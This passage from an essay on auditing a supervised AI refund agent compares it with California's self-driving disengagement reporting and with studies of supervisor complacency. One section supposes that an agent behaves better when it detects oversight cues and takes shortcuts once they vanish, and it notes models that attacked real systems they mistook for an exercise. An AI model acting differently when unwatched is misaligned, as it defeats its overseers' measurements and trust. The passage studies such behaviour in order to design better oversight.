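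Even registered forecasts need checking. Williams and colleagues found that they had entered the previous model's rate for one behaviour as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. They corrected the mistake, which had made their simulation look better in comparison.

The shop can test for the listed failure modes that haven't occurred by deliberately creating the situations in which they would. For example, it could send the agent 50 forged receipts in a test system. If the agent accepts 15 of them, the shop knows the agent has a serious weakness, but not how often customers will exploit it. If one real refund request in 1,000 comes with a forged receipt, the agent will wrongly accept about three in every 10,000 requests, or three a year. The supervised period had only about an 11% chance of including at least one of these mistakes.

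## How the supervisor and the watching affect what is found

The shop's count of 60 failed runs depends on the agent, but also on who was watching and what that person chose to stop or report. Makers of self-driving cars met this problem earlier and left a long public record of it. Their test cars carry a safety driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary, and until 2026 California required companies to report how often the driver took over.

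### Safety drivers in California

A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to human control. The driver may take over out of caution, or the car may hand over control because it has detected a fault. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. In that time, 144 cars drove 1,116,605 miles and had 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, or about one disengagement every 210 miles. The team attributed 64% of the disengagements to the cars' machine learning, mostly because a car had failed to recognise something around it.

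These were prototypes from about ten years ago, so the results can't be used to judge current cars, but the difficulties in counting would be much the same today.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Who or what started them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 | Half the car, half the driver |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 | Always the car |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 | 54% the car, 46% the driver |
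| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 | 47% the car, 53% the driver |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 | "Planned tests" |

Waymo's cars went about 1,300 times as far between disengagements as Mercedes-Benz's did. Waymo had done 95% of all the driving, so its cars were probably better, but the reports don't show how much better. The state prescribed no common format, and companies could disagree about what counted as a failure. Some may also have tested in heavier traffic or worse weather. Volkswagen reported no disengagements started by a driver in nearly 15,000 miles. Either there were none, or the company didn't report them.

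The recorded causes depended on who described them. In one accident, a Waymo car stopped before a right turn, then crept forward to get a better view of the traffic. The driver behind thought it was making the turn, moved off and hit it. The cause was logged as a "recklessly behaving road user", but Banerjee and colleagues think the car had a significant share of the responsibility.

Companies complained about the reports every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, quotes one company's founder calling them "woefully inadequate". California's Department of Motor Vehicles eventually agreed. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

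Researchers still use the measure. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's reports to look for the limits of automated driving. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) used disengagements to evaluate a single research car. The measure is probably more useful in a project like that, where the same people can apply the same rule for taking over throughout.

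California's DMV announced its new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text of the rules, *Order to Adopt*, requires companies to report each month every case in which a test driver took over in response to a system failure, with the time, the place and a plain description of the cause. The monthly reports start 120 days after the rules take effect. A company can't leave out a failure because a simulation predicts that it would have done no harm. Companies also have to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The rules define hard braking by how sharply the car slows down, so it doesn't depend on the driver's judgment.

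The narrower definition should make companies easier to compare, but it leaves out cases where a driver took over because something felt wrong, and those could reveal unknown failure modes. The shop can log every intervention with a reason, but calculate a rate using only those that followed a clear error. It can also have software count events that can be identified without judgement, as in the braking reports. One example is a second payment on the same order.

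### What an intervention hides

At another junction, a Waymo car was supposed to give way to a pedestrian but didn't stop. The safety driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle behind hit the car. Nobody knows whether the car would have braked on its own a moment later, or what would have happened if it had.

The refund desk's records have similar gaps. Suppose the supervisor stopped 20 of the 60 failed runs early, and in eight of them the agent was about to open the payment record and correct the amount, so those runs would have succeeded. The supervisor also helped in some of the 340 successful runs, for example by typing in a missing order number, and ten of these would otherwise have failed. Without the supervisor, the agent would have failed in 62 of the 400 runs. The failure rate hardly changes, from 15% to 15.5%, but the failures the reviewers study include eight that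 would not have happened and leave out ten that would.

A correction also influences the rest of the run. If the supervisor writes "check what the customer actually paid", that sentence stays in the agent's context at every later step. If the agent keeps notes between runs, the advice may help it with later customers too. A reviewer should therefore mark the first intervention in each log and judge the steps before it separately from those after it.

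The shop can replay each stopped run several times in a test system, starting just before the supervisor stepped in, to see how often the agent recovers. During live work, the supervisor can sometimes wait before stepping in. If the agent opens the wrong order, she can note the mistake and let it continue until it is about to pay. Waiting any longer would cost the shop money or expose a customer's data.

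Many interventions have nothing to do with a failure. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. These figures are consistent with Borovkov and colleagues' finding that over a third of rejections of proposals were due to operators' preferences or optional steps.

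### How attention changes

The safety drivers in California took 0.85 seconds on average to take control after an alert. For Waymo and Mercedes-Benz, reaction times grew longer as the miles accumulated, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that drivers become less alert as the cars get better. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlations are 0.19 and 0.11, so the miles driven account for less than 4% of the variation at Waymo and about 1% at Mercedes-Benz. The reaction time also leaves out the time a driver needs to notice a problem that the car hasn't detected, which is the harder part of supervising an agent with silent failures.

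Psychologists call this loss of attention automation complacency. In flight-simulator experiments in the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues gave people several tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. People missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A supervisor who answers emails while approving refunds is in much the same position.

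Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, which fits this description, although most of the proposed actions are presumably fine.

Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. By 750 sessions, they turn on fully automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, because someone who checks every action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt.

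That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how many errors either group missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Software is also easier to check than most work, because people can test it by running it.

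Fading attention could mislead the shop. If the agent really fails in 20% of runs, each half of the 400 runs contains 40 failures. A supervisor who notices 90% of them in the first half and 60% in the second will record 36 and then 24, which add up to the shop's 60. Failures will seem to have fallen by a third, although the agent hasn't changed.

### Whether the agent behaves differently when watched

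Williams and colleagues found that models can often recognise tests, and models may behave differently in them. Those measurements don't cover a supervised first period of work, so the idea that agents also behave differently there is conjecture.

The conjecture is reasonable because supervised work can contain obvious cues that someone is checking. The refund agent's instructions may mention that an employee reviews every payment. The agent may also receive approval messages, work under an unusually low payment cap, or handle test orders from the shop's own staff. A model that learned in training to behave better when someone is checking could respond to these cues, then skip more steps once they disappear.

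However, the customers and orders are mostly real, so a supervised period looks much more like ordinary use than an exam-style test does. Many failures should also happen whether or not anyone is watching. For example, if the database lists an item twice, the agent will probably overpay either way. Supervision is more likely to affect failures where the agent could follow the rule but takes a shortcut, such as skipping the identity check.

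Supervision could also make an agent behave worse, since it might check the amount less carefully if it expects an employee to check it. And a model that thinks it is in a test doesn't always behave better. When the models in Anthropic's security exercises treated real systems as part of the exercise, they attacked those systems.

The shop can find out by running the same past cases in a test system with and without the sentence about the employee. If the sentence cut the failure rate from 30% to 15%, about 120 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it cut the rate only from 20% to 15%, the shop would need about 900 runs of each. However, an agent that recognised the test might behave well in both versions. It is simpler to hide the supervision from the agent from the start. The software can log every step without telling the agent, and reviewers can read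 the logs afterwards.

### Why the findings go out of date

Organisations tend to start an agent on easy tasks, which also get the most supervision. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are Claude's estimates, which tend to overstate human involvement. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, which is one likely reason for the difference. An agent's first closely supervised logs may therefore contain little of the work in which it is most likely to fail in new ways. For example, a shop that starts its agent on single-item returns won't learn how it handles a customer who returns one of two mugs.

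People also change how they use an agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by Anthropic's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the reason, and users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January, possibly because the number of users had doubled and the new users used the agent differently. A reviewer of the October logs would have seen few failures that take half an hour to develop.

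Customers of a refund desk can adapt too. If they learn that the agent never asks for a photo of a damaged item, more of them may report damage.

New models make older findings less reliable. From August to December 2025, the coding agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent probably improved, but Claude judged the successes, and the drop in interventions could partly reflect staff paying less attention. Even if the improvement is entirely real, a list of failure modes from August would have described the December agent poorly.

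Giving an agent more autonomy allows failures that supervision used to prevent. While an employee approves every payment, the agent can't pay twice unless the employee also makes a mistake. Once the shop drops the approvals, a timeout in the payment tool is enough to cause a double payment.

### When closer watching raises the count

Better supervision can make an agent look worse. If the refund agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 16% while the share of failures that the shop's reviewers notice rises from 60% to 90%, recorded failures rise from 120 to 144 per 1,000 runs.

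A survey by Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, may show that closer watching finds more failures. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries about AI agents that communicate with customers. Of the organisations that had deployed such agents, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The figure was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature. The 74% includes this mature group, so the gap between it and the rest is wider than seven percentage points. In ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, Daniel Morris of Sinch says that the most advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner". Technical managers also reported withdrawals more often than business managers (77% against 69%), perhaps because people closer to an agent see more of what goes wrong.

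The survey can't establish this, though. Respondents rated their own safeguards, and some organisations may have built strong safeguards because they had already had to withdraw an agent. Others may run more agents, or withdraw them over smaller problems. Sixteen percent of respondents withdrew an agent because of a lack of auditability, which doesn't necessarily mean anybody saw the agent fail.

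The withdrawal rate also varies more by region than by maturity. It is 63% in Sinch's North America summary and 83% in its Asia-Pacific summary, so the difference by maturity could reflect where the organisations with mature safeguards are based. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success better than anything else in the survey.

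An organisation that tightens its supervision should expect the number of recorded failures to rise at first. If managers treat the increase as a setback, supervisors will soon learn to report less.

### Random reviews, planted errors and renewed supervision

To separate changes in the agent from changes in the supervision, the shop needs to measure failures the same way over time. It can draw 50 finished runs at random every month and have someone read them in full, whether or not anybody complained. Because the shop chooses the runs only after they finish, neither the agent nor the supervisor can treat them differently. At five minutes per run, this takes about 50 hours a year. If the failure rate is 15%, one month's sample measures it to within about ten percentage points and three months' samples to within about six. That is enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but not a rise of two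 points.

The readers of these samples can also become careless, so the shop should test them with planted errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The shop can plant an €80 refund on a €40 order in a supervisor's approval queue, with the payment tool disconnected so that approving it has no effect. It can test reviewers with altered copies of old logs.

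If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they notice about 60% of errors, and a recorded failure rate of 12% suggests a true rate of about 20%. This correction is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' real detection rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%. Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than real ones, because somebody had to think of them. The shop should base some planted errors on real failures that its reviewers missed, and tell staff that it plants errors but not when.

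After a change, the shop should go back to closer supervision for a while. California's rules for driverless test cars are a useful model. A company has to apply again to drive on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, with a different vehicle model or more than 15 miles per hour faster. It must first test with a safety driver under the new conditions. For the refund agent, similar changes would be a new type of return, a new language, weekend service or a higher payment cap.

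California's list of changes doesn't include updates to the driving software, but the shop's list should include updates to the agent's model, since a new model can change the agent's behaviour everywhere at once. Before an update, the shop can rerun its past failures in a test system. Afterwards, it can closely supervise the first 300 runs. Any failure that occurs in at least 1 in 100 runs would have at least a 95% chance of appearing in that period, though the supervisor would still have to notice it.

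After an incident, the DMV can also order a company to put safety drivers back in its cars until it shows that it has fixed the problem. The shop could similarly decide in advance that after one payment to the wrong customer, every payment will need approval again until somebody has found the cause.
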